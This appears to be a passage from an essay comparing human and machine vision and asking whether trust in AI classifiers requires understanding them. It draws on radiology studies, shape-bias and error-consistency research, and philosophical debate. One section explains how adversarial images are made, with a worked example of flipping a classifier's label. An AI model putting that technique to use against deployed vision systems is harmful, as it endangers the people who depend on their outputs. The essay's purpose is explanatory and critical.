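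The experiment shows that people can sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with their choice, but not that their ordinary reasons are false. A preference between two strangers' faces also matters so little that people may not bother to remember it. The result still poses a problem for anyone who cites face recognition as the model of a trustworthy black box, because the participants mostly didn't notice that they were holding a photo of a face they hadn't chosen.

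### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say they know a scan is bad as soon as it appears, before they have found anything wrong. Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues (2013) tested this with mammograms in *The Gist of the Abnormal*. Radiologists who saw a mammogram for a quarter of a second could tell normal from abnormal better than chance, while people without training could not.

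Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, followed this up with 49 specialists in breast imaging. Each image appeared for half a second. The radiologists rated how abnormal it was, and in most of the experiments they also clicked on the likeliest place for a fault. The standard score for such a task is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

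where H is the share of abnormal images that someone calls abnormal, F is the share of normal images that she wrongly calls abnormal, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives 0. Someone who is right about 72% of the images of each kind scores z(0.72) − z(0.28) = 0.58 + 0.58 = 1.16.

| What the radiologists saw | d′ | Equivalent share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
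| One breast, with an abnormality | 1.16 | 72% |
| The opposite breast of a woman with an abnormality | 0.59 | 62% |
| A small patch of breast that excluded the abnormality | 0.33–0.40 | 57–58% |
| Both breasts, with the fine detail removed | 0.26 | 55% |
| Ordinary reading, with no time limit | 2.5–3.0 | 89–93% |

The second row is the most surprising, because those images contained no visible sign of cancer. When the radiologists clicked on an abnormal breast, they hit the abnormality no more often than they would have by chance. Evans and colleagues concluded that radiologists pick up a signal spread across the whole breast, without knowing where the abnormality is. Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers, told WBUR (2016) that the radiologists were about 75% correct, but that nobody would ever want to do real screening in half a second.

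Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, disputed the claim about location. They pointed out that failing to find an effect isn't evidence that there is none, that a click just outside a lump counts as a miss, and that readers who guess correctly may have no idea where the lump is. They showed 12 experienced readers mammograms with a single lump for a quarter of a second. When the readers correctly reported a lump that was hard to see, they clicked on it about 11% of the time, compared with 4.4% expected by chance. When the lump was easy to see, they clicked on it about 35% of the time. In the hard images, lucky guessing could account for how often readers detected a lump without locating it. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, a follow-up study, found that radiologists also pick up the location of lumps in chest images shown for a fifth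 of a second.

Part of the disagreement may come from the images. Evans's set included tissue distortions with no clear edge, whereas Carrigan and colleagues used only lumps. Their objection also doesn't apply to the opposite-breast result, since that breast has no lump to locate. Later work, some of it by the same researchers, has found the general effect again. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that letting radiologists look for as long as they liked made no dramatic difference to this signal. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists mammograms that doctors had cleared, from women later diagnosed with cancer, and found the signal in some of those too.

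Experts such as radiologists can have real information that they cannot explain, but it is weak, and nobody treats a patient based on it alone.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

Experts can also miss something obvious without knowing it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty radiologists didn't report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

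A radiologist searching for nodules has no medical reason to notice a gorilla, and ignoring irrelevant things may help her find relevant ones. But the same habit could make her miss a disease she isn't looking for. Filippini and Wilkinson, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), looked for such misses in earlier CT scans of women with breast cancer. The cancer had been visible on the scans of 123 women, but radiologists had reported it in only 49% of them. The auditors told the local radiologists about this result and repeated the audit two years later. This time, radiologists had reported 81% of 57 visible cancers. The second audit covered different women, so the feedback may not explain the whole improvement.

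### Opaque to the viewer and opaque to science

None of the people in these experiments could have discovered by introspection what the researchers learned about them. Scientists can still learn about a process that is opaque to the person whose brain carries it out, by varying the picture and measuring the response.

A radiologist who sees a mammogram for half a second can say only that it looks bad. By altering the images, Evans and colleagues found that she relies mostly on fine detail and doesn't need to compare the two breasts. They found no evidence that she was simply judging how dense the tissue was. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that a computer's measurements of a mammogram can predict the radiologists' first impression. Researchers are still far from knowing the steps in the radiologist's brain, but they have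 learned much more about her judgment than she could have told them.

Scientists know a fair amount about the route from the eye to the recognition of an object:

1. Light-sensitive cells in the retina turn light into electrical signals. Other retinal cells compare neighbouring points, so the retina mostly reports contrast.
2. About a million nerve fibres carry the result from each eye to a relay station in the middle of the brain, which passes it on to the primary visual cortex at the back.
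3. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge at one orientation and one place. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered such cells in cats in the late 1950s, and explained them as adding up signals from points that lie in a row.
4. Cells in later areas respond to more complicated things, such as corners, curves and textures, over larger parts of the scene.
5. In the lower part of the temporal lobe, near the ears, some groups of cells respond much more to faces than to other objects. People with damage there may see perfectly well but fail to recognise their own families.

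Carrigan and colleagues cite experiments in which people could tell a coast from a city after seeing a picture for only 20 milliseconds.

The middle of the route is much less clear than its two ends. Certain cells respond to faces, but nobody can write down how the brain combines edges and curves to produce that response, or how it recognises the same face from the side, in bad light or ten years later. Many nerve fibres also run from later areas back to earlier ones, and scientists disagree about what they contribute.

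Some neuroscientists now use neural networks as models of the visual system because the networks predict the activity of brain cells well. Critics complain that this replaces one black box with another. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, answer that a model that is hard to understand can still help people understand the brain. They grant that the explanation of a trained network, if researchers find one, might be very complex, but the same could be true of the brain.

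The likeness claim is therefore right that people don't know how they see. But Baldi's "no idea" is too strong if it refers to scientists, who can partly explain human vision, much as they can partly explain InceptionV1.

### What trust in human sight rests on

People trust human vision for reasons other than understanding how it works. If their trust depended on that understanding, the experiments would have alarmed them. But people also tend to believe that they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones.

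One basis for trust is a track record. Someone who reaches for a cup finds out immediately whether she saw it correctly, and she has done this many thousands of times. Radiologists get slower and less complete feedback, so hospitals have to collect the record deliberately. Evans and colleagues cite figures from North American breast screening, where about 0.3% of women have cancer, and radiologists miss 20–30% of the cancers and recall about 10% of women for more tests. Among 10,000 women, radiologists would miss six to nine of the 30 cancers and recall about 1,000 women, of whom only 21 to 24 would have cancer. Radiologists make many errors, but doctors and patients know roughly how many to expect and can plan further tests accordingly.

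Tests and licences require people to show a record of performance before they are allowed to work. A British driving examiner asks a candidate to read a number plate from 20 metres away, but not to explain how she does it. Doctors have to pass examinations and complete supervised training before they read scans alone. Such tests are useful partly because people's eyes fail in familiar ways. Someone who can read a number plate can usually also see a pedestrian. Reading the plate would be much weaker evidence of this in a machine, which might be able to read plates but not detect pedestrians.

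Screening services also use second readers. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* reports that two radiologists independently assess every case in Australia's national programme, so the researchers could build a test set with 19 cancer cases that one of the two had missed. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 41-year-old woman whose mammogram showed a subtle distortion in only one of the two standard views. One reader didn't report it, but the other recommended a recall, and a biopsy found an invasive cancer.

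If each reader misses a quarter of cancers and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). The real figure is probably higher, because a cancer that is hard for one reader is often hard for the other. A second reader helps only to the extent that the two miss different cancers. Running the same classifier twice on the same picture would normally give the same answer.

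A person can also look again. Among the hard lumps that readers correctly detected in Carrigan's experiment, the share they could also locate rose from about 11% to 24% when they had a full second to look instead of a quarter of a second. With no time limit, radiologists can compare both breasts, enlarge a suspicious area and order another scan. Patients trust this whole procedure, and the first unexplained impression is a small part of it.

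A colleague can ask a radiologist about a particular shadow, and she can say what she thinks it is and change her mind. Her answer may not describe how she reached her first conclusion, but answering makes her look at something she may have ignored.

None of these grounds requires anyone to know how vision works, which supports the trust claim. But they require much more than pointing out that people trust their eyes. A developer who wants people to trust a classifier in the same way also has to supply the record, the tests and the independent checks.

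### Whether an untrue reason is useful

If the reasons people give are often not the true causes, whether it is useful to ask for them depends on what the listener wants to do with the answer.

Suppose a radiologist recalls a patient for more tests and points to a lump with spiky edges. The lump may have prompted the decision, or the radiologist may have had a bad feeling about the whole image and found the lump afterwards. Either way, a colleague can check whether the lump is there and whether such lumps are often cancer. If both are true, the recall is justified. The reason is useful here as a claim about the image, and it doesn't matter much whether it led to the decision.

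A stated reason also gives other people a rule to hold the speaker to. If a loan officer says she refused a loan for lack of collateral, as in Norvig's example, she implies that she would refuse anyone else with as little, and an auditor can check her other files to see whether she did.

A false explanation does little to help someone prevent a mistake or repeat a success, and it can do harm. A shopkeeper who believed the customers' explanations for choosing the right-hand stockings might order more of a particular weave, when she only had to move the display. A teacher who believed what Maier's participants said would twirl weights in front of students, which would not help them solve the problem. In both cases, a sincere and plausible answer would have stopped people from looking for the real cause, which the researchers found only by changing one thing at a time and watching what people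 did.

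## Comparisons of human and machine vision

People can't explain how they see, but they can often tell when someone else will misjudge a scene, because their own eyes fail in the same conditions. A network may be no more opaque than a person, yet its mistakes may be harder to predict. For the comparison with human vision to support trust in a classifier, the classifier's mistakes should resemble human mistakes, or at least be as easy to predict. Researchers have tested the resemblance by showing people and networks the same pictures.

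### Shape and texture

The best-known test uses pictures whose shape and surface suggest different answers, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of these pictures by combining photographs of objects with photographs of textures. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, slides small filters across a picture.) They used only photographs that all four networks they tested classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

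The score, called shape bias, ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

GoogLeNet, the network with the curve detectors, also has units that respond to circles and dogs' heads, but more than two-thirds of its answers here matched the texture. So someone can find a mechanism inside a network without knowing how much it affects the final answer.

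Networks probably use texture as a shortcut because it predicts the categories of ImageNet photographs very well. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show most shapes, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, and the same kind of network, trained on the repainted versions, managed only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after training on the originals. It also coped better with nearly every kind of distortion, except blur. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures, and engineers could change it without redesigning the network.

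Later researchers have found serious problems with the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either shapes or textures. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Many of the pictures are also unclear. When 88 people tried to name the shapes and textures, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raises the shape bias without any change to the network.

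Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time instead of putting them in conflict. They concluded that standard CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning small details of form rather than the whole outline. They also found that the preferred cue varies by field. Medical networks rely more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture. It is therefore no longer safe to say that networks see texture and people see shape. But people and the 2018 networks did give very different answers to the same pictures, and that finding still stands even if there is now a better explanation for it.

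Models that handle both pictures and text are closer to people on the original test, though not very close. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found shape biases from 53% to 74% when they asked such models to pick a category. Rewording the question could move one model's shape bias anywhere from 49% to 72% with little effect on its accuracy. Those models are now old, but more recent work on training methods has had similar results. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in networks that learn from language as well as pictures, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that networks that can also generate images lean much more towards shape than traditional CNNs.

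### Counting shared mistakes

Shape bias measures one specific difference. A more general test is whether people and networks go wrong on the same pictures. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on most pictures whatever their methods, so researchers have to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, did this with a measure they called error consistency:

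κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 pictures. If their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. κ is the agreement above this level, divided by the maximum possible above it. If 15 of each observer's 20 mistakes fall on the same pictures, both are wrong on 15 and both are right on 75, so the observed agreement is 0.90 and κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69. If they share only four mistakes, both are wrong on 4 and both are right on 64, so the observed agreement is 0.68 and κ is 0, although each observer is still 80% accurate.

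On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the 2020 results were stark.

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is a network modelled on the primate visual system, but its mistakes were almost the same as those of an ordinary ResNet-50 and hardly related to those of people. The 16 standard networks in the study also made mistakes that were more alike than those of different people. The mistakes of more accurate networks were no closer to people's on these pictures or on line drawings. They were closer on silhouettes and further away on ordinary photographs.

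*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive interpretation of κ. Suppose two observers are equally accurate, and the first copies some answers from the second and gives the rest independently. κ is the share of answers the first would have to copy to produce the observed agreement. On this interpretation, two people agree roughly as often as if one had copied a third of the other's answers, while a person and ResNet-50 agree as often as if one had copied about one in 15.

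Klein and colleagues also show that κ can't be high when accuracies differ a lot. In the 2020 silhouette test, people were right 75% of the time and networks 54%. Even if a network had been right only on pictures that people also got right, κ could not have exceeded 0.56. Unequal accuracy may therefore explain part of the gap between people and networks. Estimates of κ are also noisy, with a margin of uncertainty that spans about 0.2 even with 400 pictures. Klein and colleagues concluded that the gap between people and networks is probably real, but that many reported differences between networks could be due to chance.

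### Current models

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) reported a similar test of 45 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The test used 80 black silhouettes from the 2018 experiments, for which ten people's answers were available. Those people saw each silhouette for a fraction of a second and were right 72% of the time. The average κ between two of them was 0.489.

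Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, but only four reached 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4-Pro (0.493). The test used only 80 pictures, so the order of these four means little. The results show that the 2020 finding no longer holds as a general rule, since some networks now share people's mistakes on silhouettes about as much as people share one another's. However, the silhouettes had been public for years, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

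The likeness doesn't carry over to other tasks. Athreya and Malladi also showed each model 500 sets of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6, the most human-like model on silhouettes, agreed with people on 40% of the sets. A program that always chose the first object would have scored 39%. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 56%, while individual people make the majority choice about 86% of the time.

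Current models also fail in some ways that people would hardly expect. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual problems, some of which involve counting shapes. Three people solved 96.1% of them on average. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, solved nine, and Claude Fable 5 solved three, so at least 37 of the problems were solved by none of the six. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models did much better on the shapes of familiar objects than on abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect on both.

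### Small changes that flip an answer

The strangest failures come from adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. As in feature visualisation, a computer adjusts the pixels while keeping the network's parameters fixed, but here it starts from a photograph and raises the score of a wrong category.

The changes that fool an image classifier can be tiny because there are so many pixels. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. A positive total means "dog", and a photograph of a cat scores −6. Someone brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens all the others by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.001 to the total, but together they add 10, so the score rises to 4 and the classifier labels the cat a dog. Random changes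 of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.1. A classifier can therefore label a grainy photograph correctly and still mislabel one that looks cleaner to a person.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial changes to pictures, which fool neural networks, also fool people. They used changes that fooled many networks at once, and made the networks process pictures more like the first stage of human vision. These changes also influenced the answers of people who had little time to look. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found that adversarial changes slightly shifted human judgements.

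So people aren't completely immune to these changes to images, and at least some of what looks like nonsense in them may reflect features that both people and networks use. But the effect is much smaller in people, which matters a lot for trust. A network may label a school bus an ostrich after a change that a person barely notices, while a slight shift in people's answers would still leave nearly everyone seeing a bus. The 2018 and 2023 results also don't show how easily someone could fool a current model.

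### Networks as models of the visual system

For several years, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of brain cells. Many researchers hoped that engineers would produce good models of biological vision simply by making networks more accurate. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?*, report that this relationship no longer holds. They compared networks' predictions with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. The predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best explained about half of the variation in the cells' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted the cells' responses less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that labels ImageNet photographs better than people do, predicted them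 no better than a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks rely on different features from people. They had players of an online game mark the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object, then calculated which pixels most affected each network's decision. A network trained on adversarial images matched people most closely. More accurate networks matched people less well, partly because they used features such as background textures. The pixel maps are post-hoc explanations, and researchers have found that some methods for producing such maps are misleading. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the parts that people had marked, the networks' decisions became more like people's, and they predicted the brain cells' activity better. The divergence is therefore not inevitable, but greater accuracy alone no longer reduces it.

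Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that predicting human responses to pictures is poor evidence that a network works like human vision. They borrow the example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, though their mechanisms are entirely different. Benchmarks usually average a network's predictions over pictures that differ in many ways at once, so a good score doesn't show which features produced it. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments that change one thing at a time, as psychologists do. They say that networks judged by such experiments account for almost none of what psychologists have found about vision.

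The journal published 29 commentaries on the article, which disagreed widely. One claimed that there is an unbridgeable gap between networks and the visual cortex, while another urged psychologists to embrace networks. A third held that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain rather than a single hypothesis. This view is consistent with the texture experiments, in which the same ResNet-50 design gave very different results when trained on different pictures. A failure of one trained network is therefore weak evidence against all possible networks, but it still matters to a hospital that buys that network, because its patients are exposed to the failure.

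The clock example also limits how much this dispute matters for trust. People rely on digital and mechanical clocks equally, although they work differently, because both have good track records. The difference matters when they fail. A mechanical clock that needs winding runs slow or stops, while a digital one with a weak battery may go blank, so someone who had only owned mechanical clocks wouldn't know what to watch for in a digital one.

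### Failures that nobody expects

The main objection to the likeness claim is that people can't use their own experience of seeing to predict a classifier's mistakes. People can be opaque to one another and still be fairly predictable, because they share the same kind of eyes and brain. A passenger who finds it hard to see the road in low sun knows that the driver probably does too, and she can ask him to slow down. But nobody sitting in Pomerleau's Humvee would have guessed from their own experience of driving that a bridge was dangerous because it had no grass.

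Such failures are worse when many machines run the same network. If a thousand vehicles had used Pomerleau's network, all of them could have swerved at that bridge, while a thousand human drivers would have made different mistakes in different places. A patient who gets a second opinion from another hospital gains little if both hospitals run the same software. Even different software may help less than she expects. The highest κ in the 2020 study, 0.793, was between two networks of different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

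But copying also makes classifiers easier to check. If a tester finds a fault in one copy, every owner can learn of it, and the developer can correct all the copies. People have to be tested one by one. The ten observers' accuracy on the silhouettes ranged from 59% to 84%, so an employer who tested one of them would have learned little about the others.

#### Mapping the failures

Defenders of the likeness claim can also reply that unfamiliar failures become familiar once people look for them. Researchers discovered the reliance on texture through testing, without examining the networks' weights, and then reduced it. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) tests current models for such weaknesses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4% on one kind of task and 69% on another. Someone with these figures knows where not to rely on that model, even without knowing why it fails.

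This is a good reply, but a map of this kind covers only what testers thought to try, which tends to be what people find hard. It also goes out of date. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, accuracy on Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes rose slightly, from 78% to 81%, while agreement with people (κ) fell from 0.589 to 0.329. Accuracy at counting the colours in a chart, a different task, rose from 28% to 65%. These are small tests, so some of the change may be chance, but a hospital that had learned how the older model behaved would still have to check the new one.

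#### Human mistakes are systematic too

People often make the same mistakes, although the objection also assumes that their mistakes vary and that others will catch them. Most of the radiologists missed the gorilla in the lung scan, so a second reader would probably have missed it too. The κ of 0.489 for silhouettes measures the same problem. If two people were each right 72% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 8% of the pictures. With that κ, both are wrong on about 18%.

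A similar calculation from Athreya and Malladi's figures gives the share of pictures on which a person and a model would both be wrong.

| A person paired with | Accuracy of the partner | κ with people | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 72% | 0.489 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.589 | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.510 | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 74% | 0.315 | 14% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76% | 0.218 | 11% |

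GPT-5.5 and ViT-B/16, a much smaller image network adapted using other silhouettes, were equally accurate, but ViT-B/16 would be better for checking a person's answers because its mistakes are less like a person's. Whether unfamiliar mistakes are a drawback depends on the job. If a radiologist and a classifier each read every scan and someone looks again whenever they disagree, different mistakes are an advantage. If a classifier drives a car and a person has to take over just before it goes wrong, the person needs to be able to anticipate its mistakes.

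## Philosophical arguments on whether trust requires understanding

Unfamiliar mistakes may matter in some jobs and not in others, but it is still an open question what would justify giving a job to a system nobody understands. Philosophers have argued about this mostly with examples from medicine, where mistakes can kill people and doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain.

Some philosophers would deny that anyone can trust a classifier. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, traces the distinction between trust and mere reliance to Annette Baier, who held that only trust leaves a person open to betrayal. Someone whose alarm clock fails may be annoyed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed. If Baier is right, people can only rely on classifiers. Either way, a hospital still has to decide when to act on a classifier's output.

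Kearns argues that trust also depends on context, so a full statement of trust has the form "A trusts B to do X in context C". An English friend of his got an American driving licence in a quiet suburb, borrowed Kearns's car and drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts him to drive near home, but not in the city. Similarly, the question "Do you trust this classifier?" is incomplete unless it specifies a task and a kind of patient.

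Kearns drives without fully understanding his carburettor, since nobody has time to check everything they rely on. But somebody does understand the carburettor, and whether trust requires understanding is a harder question for systems that nobody understands.

### One standard for people and machines

Baldi and Pande defended AI by saying that brains are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues made a more careful argument of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). It goes roughly like this:

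1. People accept decisions from judges, doctors and officials who often can't say accurately how they reached them.
2. Nothing about algorithms in general justifies asking more of them.
3. So algorithms should not have to be more transparent than people.

The first premise has good experimental support, including Nisbett and Wilson's work. Zerilli and colleagues still wanted explanations of algorithms, but they wanted the kind of reasons people give one another, about aims and evidence, rather than descriptions of a system's internal architecture.

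In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reject the second premise. They argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation, and apply this to areas including automated transport.

A double standard could be fair for several reasons. One network may make decisions for a million people, so a hidden fault in it can do far more harm than one doctor's bad habit. Inspecting a network is also much easier than inspecting a brain, and it is reasonable to ask for more where inspection is easier. Airliners have to carry flight recorders and bicycles don't, although cyclists are no better than pilots at explaining their crashes. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* adds that a patient can talk with a human decision-maker.

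A defender of equal standards can reply that most of these are reasons for more testing, which doesn't require anyone to understand the network's steps. Conversation is harder to replace, but a machine could also supply claims that someone else can check against the scan.

Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a minimum standard. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) calls it a powerful objection to banning opaque systems, but notes that interpretable systems may still have advantages that justify preferring them. Someone struck by how badly people explain themselves could also equalize the standards for people and AI by asking more of people, as screening services do when they require a second reader.

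### Drugs and reliable processes

The philosopher Alex John London based his defence of black boxes on drugs rather than brains in *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019). Hatherley and colleagues quote his two main examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although it remains uncertain why it works. The argument is:

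1. Doctors may prescribe a drug that nobody can explain if there is good evidence that it works.
2. A classifier that nobody can explain can have equally good evidence behind it.
3. So doctors may rely on such a classifier.

London added that preferring a less accurate model carries risks for patients. He argued that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits offset those risks.

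The comparison is good, but a drug is more stable than a classifier. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, so doctors can apply the results of a trial of one batch to the next. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* points out that training is highly sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including the order of the examples. A developer who retrains a network may therefore produce one that behaves differently from the network in the trial. London's defenders can answer that hospitals should keep the tested version and test any replacement, which meets the objection but slows updates.

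Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the position a more general basis in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They apply reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. A person with good eyesight who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it's there even if she has never heard of a retina. Their version, computational reliabilism, holds that people can establish that an algorithm is reliable without following its steps. They can validate its results, check that it holds up under small changes, look at its past successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma add that a doctor who has a reliable result must still consider whether acting on it would be good for the patient.

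Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate classifier may not make patients healthier, because doctors have to act on its output. They cite research suggesting that people are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice when it seems opaque. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone, a black box is right 90% of the time, and a readable model is right 87% of the time. If doctors adopt the black box's answer in 40% of cases and the readable model's in 80%, regardless of who is right, the results are

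black box: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 80% = 84%

readable model: 0.8 × 87% + 0.2 × 80% = 85.6%

The less accurate model does more good in this invented case. But it isn't clear that doctors would follow a readable model more often. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments, people who could see a simple formula for apartment prices followed it no more closely than people who couldn't.

Hatherley and colleagues disagree with London less than it may seem. London allowed that other benefits could offset lower accuracy if someone showed that they exist, and better use by doctors would be such a benefit. Hatherley and colleagues agree that opaque systems could do patients a lot of good, and reject only the view that accuracy should always come first. They differ from London mostly over who has to show that the other benefits exist.

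The more serious difficulty for reliabilism, which philosophers call the generality problem, is deciding which cases to count. Every patient belongs to many groups, and a classifier may be reliable for some of them but not others. The problem is easiest to see in Hinton's best-known example.

### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020, Hinton asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and a black-box AI surgeon that couldn't explain how it worked but had a 90% cure rate. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

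If the two rates describe the same kind of patient, a ban would result in ten fewer cures for every 100 patients. That is a strong argument against a ban, but it doesn't oblige anyone to choose the AI. A patient who would prefer the human surgeon can still want other people to have the choice. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that trust involves a decision to act, which depends on a person's interests, resources and attitude to risk as well as on the evidence. Two patients who know the same things about the AI surgeon could therefore reasonably choose differently.

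#### Where the rates come from

In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo says the choice between a human and an AI depends on where their success rates come from, because the human may have treated the most difficult cases.

This could explain the whole difference. Suppose both surgeons cure 95% of easy patients and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of the AI's patients are easy, and only 40% of the human's are, then

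AI: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

human: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

The surgeons are equally good, even though their cure rates are exactly those in Hinton's example. Researchers could discover this without understanding the AI by running a trial that assigns patients to surgeons at random.

#### Patients unlike those in the trial

A fair trial can still mislead a hospital whose patients differ from those in the trial. Suppose the AI cures 90% of patients like those it was tested on, but only 40% of other patients, while the human cures 80% of both. If u is the share of patients who are unlike those in the trial, the AI's overall cure rate is

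0.9(1 − u) + 0.4u = 0.9 − 0.5u

This falls to 80% when u is 0.2 (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%), and the AI no longer has an advantage. The break-even value of u depends on how badly the AI does with unfamiliar patients.

| AI's cure rate for unfamiliar patients | Share of unfamiliar patients that removes its advantage |
|---|---|
| 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 0% | 11% |

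A network's lead over specialists can be much smaller than ten points. Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* cites a study in which a network made the wrong referral for 5.5% of eye scans, while the two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. If such a network were right for only 40% of unfamiliar patients, and the specialists did as well as before, its lead would disappear if about one patient in 45 were unfamiliar. The lead was also much smaller when the specialists could see the patient's history and notes, as they normally would.

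#### What understanding could add

If the hospital knew which patients the AI surgeon was bad with, it could send them to the human surgeon. With 20% unfamiliar patients, the cure rate would then be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%, which is better than either surgeon alone. Identifying only half of the unfamiliar patients would give 84%. Understanding the AI's steps is one way to identify these patients. An engineer who learned that the AI located a tumour's edge by its contrast with healthy tissue could predict trouble in patients with scars there before anyone operated on such a patient.

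Testing could supply the same knowledge if someone thought to try the AI on patients with scars. Ten patients could be enough, because a surgeon who cures 90% of such patients has only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of curing four or fewer out of ten. Four cures in ten would therefore be a very clear warning.

Knowing which groups to test is difficult. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as diabetes or an earlier operation, divide patients into 1,024 groups, so a trial with 1,000 patients would have about one in each. It could detect a problem that affects all diabetics but would probably miss one that affects only diabetics with scars and a pacemaker. This is the generality problem in practice, because the group that matters most to a particular patient may be too small for the AI to have a track record in it. Even a partial understanding of the AI's steps would help testers choose among the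 groups.

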